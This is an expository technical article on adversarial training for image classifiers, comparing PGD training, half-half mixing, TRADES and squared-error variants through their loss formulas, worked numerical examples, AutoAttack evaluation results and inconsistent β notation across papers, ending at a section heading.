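# Adversarial training losses that weigh natural accuracy against robustness: PGD training, half-half mixing, TRADES and squared error

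## Adversarial examples, PGD attacks and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a family of methods for training a neural network, most often an image classifier, to give correct answers even when someone deliberately alters its input. A change too slight for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier mislabel a photograph it had labeled correctly. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Adversarial training generates these examples during training and uses them in the loss, in ways that differ between variants. The resulting networks withstand attacks far better than ordinary ones, but they usually classify unaltered images less accurately.

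### Softmax, cross-entropy and KL divergence

A classifier with $K$ classes computes one real number for each class, called a logit and written $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the highest probability. During training, the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the true class $y$:

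$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y$$

Cross-entropy is zero when the network puts all its probability on the true class, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The natural loss is the cross-entropy on the unmodified image, and the adversarial loss is the cross-entropy on the attacked image with the same true label.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ and needs no label:

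$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value.

Suppose a network is given a picture of a cat and produces logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and deer. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the natural loss is 0.41. An attack then shifts the logits to 1, 1.5 and 0. The probabilities become 0.33, 0.55 and 0.12, the predicted class changes to dog, and the adversarial loss is 1.10. The KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions is 0.24, regardless of the picture's true label.

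### What the attacker may change

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples relative to an image $x$ that the classifier labels correctly. An adversarial example is another image within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that has valid pixel values and that the classifier labels differently. The threat model is the set of images that the attacker may choose from.

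Most work on adversarial training measures distance by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any pixel value. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the usual limit is $\epsilon = 8/255$. Image files store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit allows a change of at most 8 per value, about 3% of the range. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once.

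Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), who run the public leaderboard *RobustBench* for robust classifiers, set limits on image changes small enough that the true label should stay the same. They also assume a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model, including its weights. They concede that resisting such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in a wider sense. For example, a rotated or colour-shifted image can lie far outside the limit and still be easy to recognise.

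### The min-max problem and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a permitted perturbation, and training adjusts the weights to minimize it.

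Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack begins at a random point inside the allowed set. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. PGD keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the same step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction. Last comes the projection $\Pi$, which pulls any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge. In symbols, one round is

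$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

A common setting is ten rounds with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used it for both training and testing. A red value that starts at 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If a step takes it from 107 to 109, the projection returns the value to 108. Ten steps of 2 can move a value from one end of that range to the other.

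The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step. It needs much less compute than PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that at large $\epsilon$ a network can overfit to the narrow set of examples FGSM produces and show no robustness against PGD. They trusted PGD because, when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients would not find examples with much higher loss.

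For the outer problem, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the weights with the gradient of the loss at the attacked images. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this lowers the worst-case loss if the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition strictly holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

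### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is ideally the share it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation, but computing this is intractable in general. Researchers instead report the share it classifies correctly under a particular attack. A stronger attack might cause more errors, so the reported figure is an upper bound on the true one, and it means little without the name of the attack and the size of the perturbation.

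The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues depended heavily on the attack. The network classified 87.3% of the test images correctly with no attack, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) tabulates the tests behind several dozen published defences. They range from FGSM to PGD with 1,000 steps, and accuracies from such different tests are not comparable.

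AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built to end this confusion, is now the standard test. They found several problems with ordinary PGD. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice leaves the attack stuck below the maximum, however many steps it takes. The cross-entropy can also fail when the network is extremely confident, because $p_y$ is then so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. Large logits alone can cause this, since multiplying them all by a large constant can raise the network's confidence without changing its decisions. In one published defence that Croce and Hein tested, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

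AutoAttack therefore combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls and continue from the best point so far. One of these maximises the cross-entropy. The other uses a ratio of differences between logits, so that a common scaling factor cancels out; in its basic form the ratio is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

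where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. AutoAttack aims a variant of this loss at nine wrong classes in turn. The remaining two attacks work differently: FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

Accuracy is usually higher under 20-step PGD than under AutoAttack because AutoAttack uses that worst-case rule and stronger versions of PGD. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 networks, in percent. TRADES is a training loss that penalises the KL divergence between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images.

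| Network | Clean | PGD variant, cross-entropy | PGD variant, logit ratio | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| A defence by Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |

The original publication reported 56.43% robust accuracy for the TRADES network, about three points too high. The published figure for the defence in the last row was 66.9%, but most of that robustness did not exist. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than published for all but one of 49 networks, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 of them.

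The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack varies even among sound methods, so a gain under PGD may nearly vanish under AutoAttack. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that ReBAT, a recent adversarial training method, reaches 55.77% under 20-step PGD and 50.72% under AutoAttack. Using a stronger attack during training raises accuracy under PGD by about one point, to 56.79%, but accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.2 points, to 50.91%.

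Accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues describe a network whose accuracy fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% when they ran Square Attack, a random search, with 30 restarts. Their leaderboard now flags networks on which Square Attack is more successful than the gradient attacks, a sign that the gradients are misleading.

### Datasets, networks and robust overfitting

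Most controlled comparisons of training losses use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, truck and ship. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images spread over 100 classes and is much harder.

Most of the networks are residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and about 11 million weights. PreActResNet-18 is similar but orders the operations inside each block differently. WideResNets have many more channels per layer, and their names give their depth and width. WideResNet-28-10, for example, has 28 layers, ten times the basic width and about 36 million weights. Network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, they ended up predicting the same class for every image,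 although the same networks could learn the task with ordinary training.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists ordinary accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 93.02% for ResNet-18 and 96.0% for WideResNet-28-10. Its 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The most robust of them, a far larger WideResNet, reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained models average 66.61% clean accuracy and 32.12% under AutoAttack.

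Robust accuracy also depends on how long a network is trained. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network whose robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% and then fell to 48.6%, even as its robust training loss kept decreasing. They called this robust overfitting. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. Using early stopping can change which method comes out ahead in a comparison.

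### Frontiers

Most adversarial training losses contain a weight that sets the relative importance of robustness and natural accuracy. Each value of the weight yields a network whose natural and robust accuracy can be plotted as a point. A method's frontier is the set of points it can reach where neither accuracy can rise without the other falling.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports both kinds of movement on this plane. Its method trains on a mixture of perturbation sizes, and one setting controls how often it draws unperturbed images. On WideResNet-28-10, raising that setting from 1 to 2 increased clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. This was a trade, so both points may lie on the frontier. On ResNet-18, the same change increased clean accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77% and accuracy at 8/255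 from 43.45% to 44.85%, so the point for the lower setting is not on the frontier.

A frontier depends on the network, dataset and attack, so a comparison of losses has to hold these fixed. More training data, for example, can move the frontier outward, as *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) notes about methods that add unlabelled images.

Suppose method A reaches 85% clean and 50% robust accuracy, and method B reaches 82% and 52%. B may still not be the more robust method, because a different weight might have taken A to 82% and 52% too. In that case the two losses are equivalent, and the experimenters chose different compromises. A different weight might also have taken A to 82% and 53%, which would make A better. Distinguishing these cases requires results from several weights for each method, or at least from two networks with nearly equal clean accuracy.

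Some papers avoid the problem by averaging the two accuracies. In the ReBAT comparison, the stronger training attack raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.2 points but cut clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%, so the average fell from 66.4 to 64.2. Few people would accept that tradeoff, but the average assumes that a point of clean accuracy is worth as much as a point of robust accuracy. Whether it is depends on how often the classifier will face an attacker.

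## How one weighted formula yields the different training losses

A trainer who wants both natural accuracy and robustness can start from the natural loss and add a penalty for whatever an attack changes. A weight β on the penalty then sets the balance between the two aims. Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generalist*, wrote several existing losses in this one form before proposing their own method, which trains separate networks on natural and attacked images and merges their weights. The common formula is

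$$L_\beta = \ell(x,y) + \beta\,R(x,x',y)$$

where $x$ is the unmodified image, $x'$ the attacked image, $y$ the true label and $\ell$ the cross-entropy. $R$ is the robustness penalty. A choice of $R$ and β gives a particular training method.

### The difference penalty

The simplest penalty is the rise in loss that the attack causes:

$$R = \ell(x',y) - \ell(x,y)$$

This is the difference penalty, adversarial loss minus natural loss. Putting it into the common formula and collecting terms gives

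$$L_\beta = (1-\beta)\,\ell(x,y) + \beta\,\ell(x',y)$$

With β = 0, only the natural loss remains, which gives standard training. With β = 1/2, the natural and adversarial losses count equally, which is half-half mixing. With β = 1, the natural loss cancels and only the adversarial loss remains, which gives PGD training. Other values between 0 and 1 give other weighted averages of the two losses.

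The unmodified image is among the images the attacker may choose, so the highest loss within the permitted set is never below the natural loss. The difference penalty therefore cannot be negative if the attack finds the true maximum, but a poor attack can end at an image with a lower loss than the original, making the penalty negative.

When β is above 1, the coefficient $1-\beta$ is negative, so a higher natural loss lowers the total. Suppose network A has a natural loss of 0.40 and an adversarial loss of 0.90, while network B has 0.70 and 0.95. A is better on both counts. At β = 1 the totals are 0.90 for A and 0.95 for B, so the better network has the lower total. At β = 2 they are 1.40 and 1.20, and B now has the lower total only because its two losses are closer together. A setting such as β = 6, which is common for TRADES, therefore makes little sense for the difference penalty.

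### Mixing natural and attacked images

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave half-half mixing its formula in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Szegedy and other colleagues had already trained on a mixture of natural and attacked images, but their attack was too slow for extensive experiments. The new paper introduced the one-step attack FGSM and used it in the loss

$$\alpha\,\ell(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x,y)),\,y\big)$$

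so α corresponds to 1 − β. All the experiments used α = 0.5. It was an initial guess that worked well enough, and Goodfellow and colleagues did not try other values.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used the mixed loss mainly to lower the error on ordinary images. On the MNIST handwritten digits, it reduced one network's test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, trained five times with a different stopping rule, averaged 0.78%. Error on examples from FGSM, the one-step attack used in training, fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The gains in natural accuracy were small, and the large gain in robustness was only against that attack.

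The same paper also contains a small, exactly solvable version of training on attacked inputs alone. Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, here labelled −1 and 1. Its loss depends on the margin $m = y(w^\top x + b)$, where $w$ holds one weight per pixel value and $b$ is a constant. The worst perturbation lowers the margin by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and FGSM finds that perturbation. The adversarial loss is then

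$$\log\left(1+e^{\,\epsilon\|w\|_1 - m}\right)$$

If the attack reduces the margin by one unit, an image with margin 2 has a natural loss of 0.127 and an adversarial loss of 0.313, a difference of 0.186. For an image with margin 6, the difference is only 0.004. The difference penalty thus fades once the classifier is confident enough to withstand the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues contrasted this with ordinary weight decay, which keeps penalizing large weights however wide the margins are.

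In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied mixed training to ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with attacked versions and gave each attacked image a relative weight of 0.3. The attacked images therefore made up 4.8 of the 20.8 units of total weight, which corresponds to β ≈ 0.23. Each image appears in a batch either clean or attacked, so the loss matches the common formula on average over random batches, not for each image. Splitting the batch also saves computation, since the network processes each image only once in the weight update.

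Kurakin and colleagues also had a technical reason for mixing. They used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network by their average and spread over the current batch, and found that training at this scale succeeded only when each batch contained both natural and attacked images.

Clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%, while accuracy under a one-step attack at 8/255 rose from 27.2% to 74.5%. Under a multi-step version of that attack, accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network with standard training, so the network had gained almost no robustness to stronger attacks. Using multi-step attacks during training did not produce robustness either.

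Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained on examples from FGSM, a one-step attack, sometimes classified attacked images more accurately than natural ones. They called this effect label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label by a simple rule, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The adversarial loss is then probably lower than the natural loss, which would make the difference penalty negative. The effect vanished when the attack took several steps or did not use the true label, so they trained on a one-step attack aimed at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

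PGD training is the case β = 1, which drops the natural loss. According to Kurakin and colleagues, Huang and colleagues had already trained on batches made up entirely of attacked images in 2015. Kurakin and colleagues found that batches that mixed natural and attacked images worked better on ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues added PGD and the min-max problem in 2017.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, returned to mixing, keeping the PGD attack but minimising the sum of the natural and adversarial losses. This performed better in their experiments than solving the min-max problem literally and helped preserve clean accuracy. They called the method mixed-minibatch PGD. Their sum is exactly twice the half-half loss, so the same networks minimise both, but doubling the loss also doubles its gradient, which has much the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

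### Penalties on the change in prediction

The difference penalty depends only on the probability of the true class before and after the attack, so it doesn't measure how the attack redistributes probability among the wrong classes. Adversarial logit pairing, TRADES and the squared-error variant of TRADES all compare the whole prediction on the natural image with the whole prediction on the attacked one.

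Kannan and colleagues compared logits. Writing $z$ and $z'$ for the natural and attacked logits, their loss is, in a later paper's notation,

$$\alpha\,\ell(x',y) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x,y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\|z-z'\|_2$$

This version uses the unsquared Euclidean distance between the logits, although the accompanying text calls it an $\ell_2$ loss, which often means the squared distance. The weight α multiplies the difference penalty from the common formula, and the weight 1/λ multiplies a further penalty on the logits.

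Logit pairing can penalise changes that have little or no effect on the prediction. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of (2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 3) give identical predictions, but their squared distance is 27. Logits of (10, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) both put more than 99.9% of the probability on the first class, but their squared distance is 100. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) describes a more serious weakness, which is that the defence can make these attacks fail without making the model robust.

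TRADES compares probabilities. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it from an upper bound on the error under attack. Let $p$ be the network's prediction on the natural image and $q$ its prediction on the attacked image, each a list of class probabilities. With the KL divergence as the penalty, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{TRADES}} = -\log p_y + \beta\,\max_{x'}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

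where the maximum runs over all permitted images $x'$. The natural loss keeps a weight of 1 however large β becomes.

Zhang and colleagues do not actually write KL. Their formula has a general loss $\mathcal{L}$ in both places, and they choose cross-entropy for it. The cross-entropy between two predictions is the KL divergence plus the entropy of $p$, which measures how uncertain the natural prediction is:

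$$-\sum_i p_i\log q_i = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - \sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

The entropy does not depend on the attacked image, so the same image maximises both the cross-entropy and the KL divergence. The choice between them does affect the weight update, because a cross-entropy penalty also pushes the natural prediction towards certainty. Wang and Wang describe the TRADES penalty as the KL divergence, which is what the name usually means. Zhang and colleagues also allow swapping $p$ and $q$ in the penalty, which gives a slightly different loss.

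Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, replaced the KL divergence with the squared distance between probability vectors,

$$\|p-q\|_2^2 = \sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2$$

on the ground that their theory needs a measure built from a true distance, and the KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. They made the replacement in both PGD training and TRADES. This penalty resembles logit pairing moved to the other side of the softmax, where constants added to the logits no longer matter.

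The natural loss changes too. The general definition of TRADES that Pang and colleagues give has the same measure of distance in both terms. Let $e_y$ be the label written as a probability vector, with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Their squared-error version of PGD training minimises $\|e_y-q\|_2^2$, and their squared-error version of TRADES minimises

$$\|e_y-p\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|p-q\|_2^2$$

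A version that kept cross-entropy for the natural term would be a different loss, with a different balance at the same β.

Writing the label as $e_y$ also makes the original losses easier to compare. The KL divergence from $e_y$ to a prediction is just the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class, so

$$-\log p_y = \mathrm{KL}(e_y\|p), \qquad -\log q_y = \mathrm{KL}(e_y\|q)$$

PGD training measures the distance from the label to the attacked prediction directly. TRADES instead measures the distance from the label to the natural prediction and the distance from the natural prediction to the attacked one.

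### When the KL and difference penalties agree

The difference penalty is the logarithm of a ratio:

$$-\log q_y - (-\log p_y) = \log\frac{p_y}{q_y}$$

The KL divergence contains the same kind of log-ratio for every class and averages them, with the natural prediction as the weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p_y\log\frac{p_y}{q_y} + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If the natural prediction is certain and correct, then $p_y = 1$ and every other $p_i$ is 0. The sum over the wrong classes is zero, so the KL divergence equals the difference penalty. For the same attacked image, TRADES with β = 1 and PGD training then have the same loss, $-\log q_y$.

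For any other natural prediction, the penalties agree only for particular attacked predictions, such as one identical to the natural prediction, where both are zero. They nearly agree when the network's natural prediction is nearly certain of the true class. For example, if the first class is the true one and an attack changes the prediction from (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the difference penalty is 4.60 and the KL divergence is 4.52.

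Adversarially trained networks are often much less certain than that. For example, one might predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the natural input and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) on the attacked input, where the first class is again the correct one. The attack changes the predicted class from the first to the second.

| Class | Natural $p_i$ | Attacked $q_i$ | $\log(p_i/q_i)$ | $p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
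| 1 (true) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.560 | 0.392 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.916 | −0.183 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The difference penalty is the log-ratio for class 1, the true class, which is 0.560. The KL divergence is the sum of the last column, 0.208. It is smaller because class 1 has only 70% of the weight in the average, and because the attack raised the probability of class 2, which makes that class's log-ratio negative.

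Squared error behaves in a similar way. The squared distance from the label to the attacked prediction expands into

$$\|e_y-q\|_2^2 = \|e_y-p\|_2^2 + \|p-q\|_2^2 + 2\,(e_y-p)^\top(p-q)$$

In the example this is 0.62 = 0.14 + 0.18 + 0.30. The first two terms on the right add up to the squared-error TRADES loss at β = 1, and the last term is the difference between that loss and the squared-error PGD training loss. The last term is zero when $p = e_y$, the same condition as before.

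The next table gives the value of each loss for this one image, with both predictions held fixed.

| Training loss | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | $-\log 0.7$ | 0.357 |
| Half-half mixing | (0.357 + 0.916) / 2 | 0.636 |
| PGD training | $-\log 0.4$ | 0.916 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 0.357 + 0.208 | 0.565 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 0.357 + 1.251 | 1.608 |
| PGD training, squared error | 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.01 | 0.620 |
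| TRADES, squared error, β = 1 | 0.14 + 0.18 | 0.320 |
| TRADES, squared error, β = 6 | 0.14 + 1.08 | 1.220 |

The values in this table show how the balance between natural accuracy and robustness shifts. The penalty makes up 37% of the TRADES loss at β = 1 and 78% at β = 6. A lower value does not mean a better method, because each row measures the same two predictions on a different scale.

Logit pairing is missing from the table because the probabilities do not determine its value. If the logits equalled the logarithms of these probabilities, the squared distance between the clean and attacked logits would be 1.15. Adding 1 to every attacked logit would raise the distance to 4.87 without changing any of the probabilities.

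### Different penalties, different attacks

The common formula gives the loss that the trainer minimises, but it does not specify how the attacker finds $x'$. Wang and Wang define the attack separately, as PGD on the cross-entropy with the true label. Changing only the penalty to the KL divergence and keeping that attack produces a hybrid rather than TRADES, because the attacker in TRADES maximises the KL divergence and never uses the label.

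The two goals can lead to different images. Suppose the natural prediction is still (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the attacker can reach an image that gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) or one that gives (0.45, 0.54, 0.01). The adversarial losses are 0.916 and 0.799, so an attacker who uses the label picks the first image. The KL divergences are 0.208 and 0.341, so a TRADES attacker picks the second, mainly because the probability of class 3 falls from 0.1 to 0.01, which hardly affects whether the classifier gets the answer right.

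The gap is wider for images that the network already misclassifies. If the true class in the worked example is class 2 instead, the natural prediction is wrong and the perturbation corrects it. The natural loss is then 1.609, the adversarial loss 0.693 and the difference penalty −0.916. An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy would reject this perturbation, since the unperturbed image has a higher loss. The KL divergence is still 0.208, so a TRADES attacker may well choose the perturbation, and the penalty then penalises a change that would have corrected the prediction. For such an image, only the natural loss trains the network towards the right answer.

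An attack without labels has the advantage of removing the direct route for label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues had already suggested a very similar attack, which maximises the cross-entropy between the predictions on the clean and perturbed images, an idea they took from Miyato and colleagues. An attack without labels also lets the trainer compute the penalty on unlabelled images, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

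The TRADES attack can't start from the unmodified image, as an attack on the cross-entropy can. At that point the two predictions are the same, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to move in. Zhang and colleagues therefore first add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 they then take ten steps of 0.007 within a limit of 0.031, just under 8/255.

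Logit pairing differs from TRADES on this point too. According to Zhang and colleagues, its attack maximises the ordinary cross-entropy with the label, and the trainer uses the distance between logits only to update the weights.

### Gradients through both predictions

In PGD training, the gradient for the weight update passes only through the attacked prediction. In TRADES, with the attacked image held fixed, it passes through both the natural and attacked predictions. An update can therefore shrink the TRADES penalty by moving either prediction toward the other. Moving the natural prediction toward the attacked one makes the network less accurate on natural images.

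The derivatives for the worked example show how strong this effect can be. With respect to the natural logit $z_k$ of class $k$, the derivative of the penalty is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_k} = p_k\left(\log\frac{p_k}{q_k} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right)$$

For the true class this is 0.7 × (0.560 − 0.208) = 0.246. The derivative of the natural loss with respect to the same logit is $p_y - 1 = -0.3$. At β = 1 the two add up to −0.054, so gradient descent slightly raises the natural logit of the true class. At β = 6 the sum is +1.175, so gradient descent lowers that logit, which by itself reduces the probability the network assigns to the correct class on the unmodified image.

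With β = 6, the difference penalty would give (1 − 6) × (−0.3) = +1.5 for the same derivative. So although the natural loss in TRADES always has a positive weight, a large β can push the natural prediction in much the same direction as a negative weight would.

This calculation treats the natural and attacked logits as if they could move independently. In a real network they depend on the same weights, and the penalty also pushes up the true-class logit on the attacked image. An update that raises the attacked logit will often raise the natural one too. Experiments are needed to determine how the two effects add up.

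PGD training and TRADES move the attacked prediction towards different targets. In PGD training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the attacked logits is $q - e_y$, or (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1) in the example, which moves the attacked prediction towards the label. For the KL penalty in TRADES, the derivative is $q - p$, or (−0.3, 0.3, 0), which moves it towards the natural prediction. The natural prediction gives the true class a probability of only 0.7, so the penalty does not push the attacked probability of that class any higher than that.

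### Why β has no common scale

In the worked example, the difference penalty is 0.560, the KL divergence is 0.208 and the squared distance is 0.18. Using the same β for all three therefore gives them unequal influence. No fixed conversion factor corrects this, because the penalties grow at different rates.

If the attack moves the prediction only half as far, from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.55, 0.35, 0.1), the difference penalty falls to 0.241, the KL divergence to 0.057 and the squared distance to 0.045. The β at which the KL penalty matches the difference penalty at β = 1 rises from about 2.7 in the original example to about 4.2. For small changes in prediction, the difference penalty shrinks in proportion to the change, while the KL divergence and the squared distance shrink roughly with its square.

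At the other extreme, the squared distance between two probability vectors cannot exceed 2, while the KL divergence has no upper limit. For the nearly certain network above, whose prediction changed from (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the KL divergence is 4.52 and the squared distance is 1.91. So a few images that badly fool the network can dominate a batch's average KL penalty far more easily than its average squared distance.

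For the image in the worked example, squared-error TRADES puts more than twice as much weight on robustness, relative to natural accuracy, as the KL version does at the same β. The squared distance is slightly smaller than the KL divergence, but the natural loss shrinks much more, from 0.357 with cross-entropy to 0.14 with squared error. The penalty is therefore 1.29 times the natural loss with squared error, compared with 0.58 times with KL.

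Pang and colleagues used β = 6 for both forms of TRADES in their basic experiments, but this does not mean that the two forms made the same compromise between natural accuracy and robustness. In their main results, with larger networks and generated training images, they used β values of 3 and 4 for squared error.

### Symbols in the literature

Papers use α, β and λ for several different quantities. The table converts the main ones to the β of the common formula.

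| Source | Symbol | What it multiplies | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | α | Natural loss in a mixture | β = 1 − α |
| Kurakin and colleagues | λ | Each attacked image, in a batch with $k$ attacked images out of $m$ | β = λ$k$ / ($m$ − $k$ + λ$k$) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1/λ | TRADES penalty | β = 1/λ |
| Pang and colleagues | β | TRADES penalty, KL or squared error | none needed |

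Yin and Ruan's *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* uses two conventions. It writes the mixture as (1 − λ) times the natural loss plus λ times the adversarial loss, with λ between 0 and 1. This λ is the same as the β of the difference penalty, and λ = 1 gives PGD training. For TRADES and its squared-error variant, which the paper calls TRADES (LSE) or TRADES (S), it uses a separate trade-off factor β, which is not limited to 1 and is set to 6.

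The name PGD-AT, short for PGD adversarial training, does not always refer to the same loss. Yin and Ruan reserve it for the case λ = 1, while *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-off* (Kundu, Pedram and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the weighted mixture at any λ. A result labelled PGD-AT may therefore come from training on attacked images alone or on a mixture, and the two can differ considerably in clean accuracy. The 2022 paper's own method splits each batch into natural and attacked halves and weights the two losses equally, producing a network whose balance between accuracy and robustness the user can adjust after training.

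The inverse notation for TRADES causes the most confusion. Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments with 1/λ = 1 and 1/λ = 6, so a *smaller* λ puts more weight on robustness. In their theory for two classes, λ appears inside the loss function, dividing its argument, and 1/λ becomes an ordinary multiplier only in the version for many classes. When another paper reports TRADES with "λ = 6", it almost always means β = 6, which is 1/λ = 6 in the original notation. Taken literally, λ = 6 would give β ≈ 0.17, a much weaker penalty than either setting in their main experiments.

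## The theoretical case for TRADES

Zhang and colleagues derived the TRADES penalty from an upper bound on robust error, the share of inputs on which an attacker can make the classifier wrong. Their theorems cover two classes, with the label $y$ equal to −1 or 1. The classifier computes a single score $f(x)$ and predicts its sign, so it classifies an input correctly when $f(x)y$ is positive. The decision boundary is the set of inputs with a score of zero.

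### Natural error and boundary error

An attacker can succeed on an input for two reasons. The classifier may already be wrong about the unmodified input, or it may be right but so close to the decision boundary that a permitted perturbation carries the input across. The share of inputs in the first group is the natural error, and the share in the second is the boundary error. No input belongs to both groups, so

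$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f)$$

This equation holds exactly for every classifier, whatever loss it was trained with. The TRADES network that Croce and Hein tested had a natural error of 15.08% and a boundary error of 31.84% under AutoAttack.

### An example in which the two errors conflict

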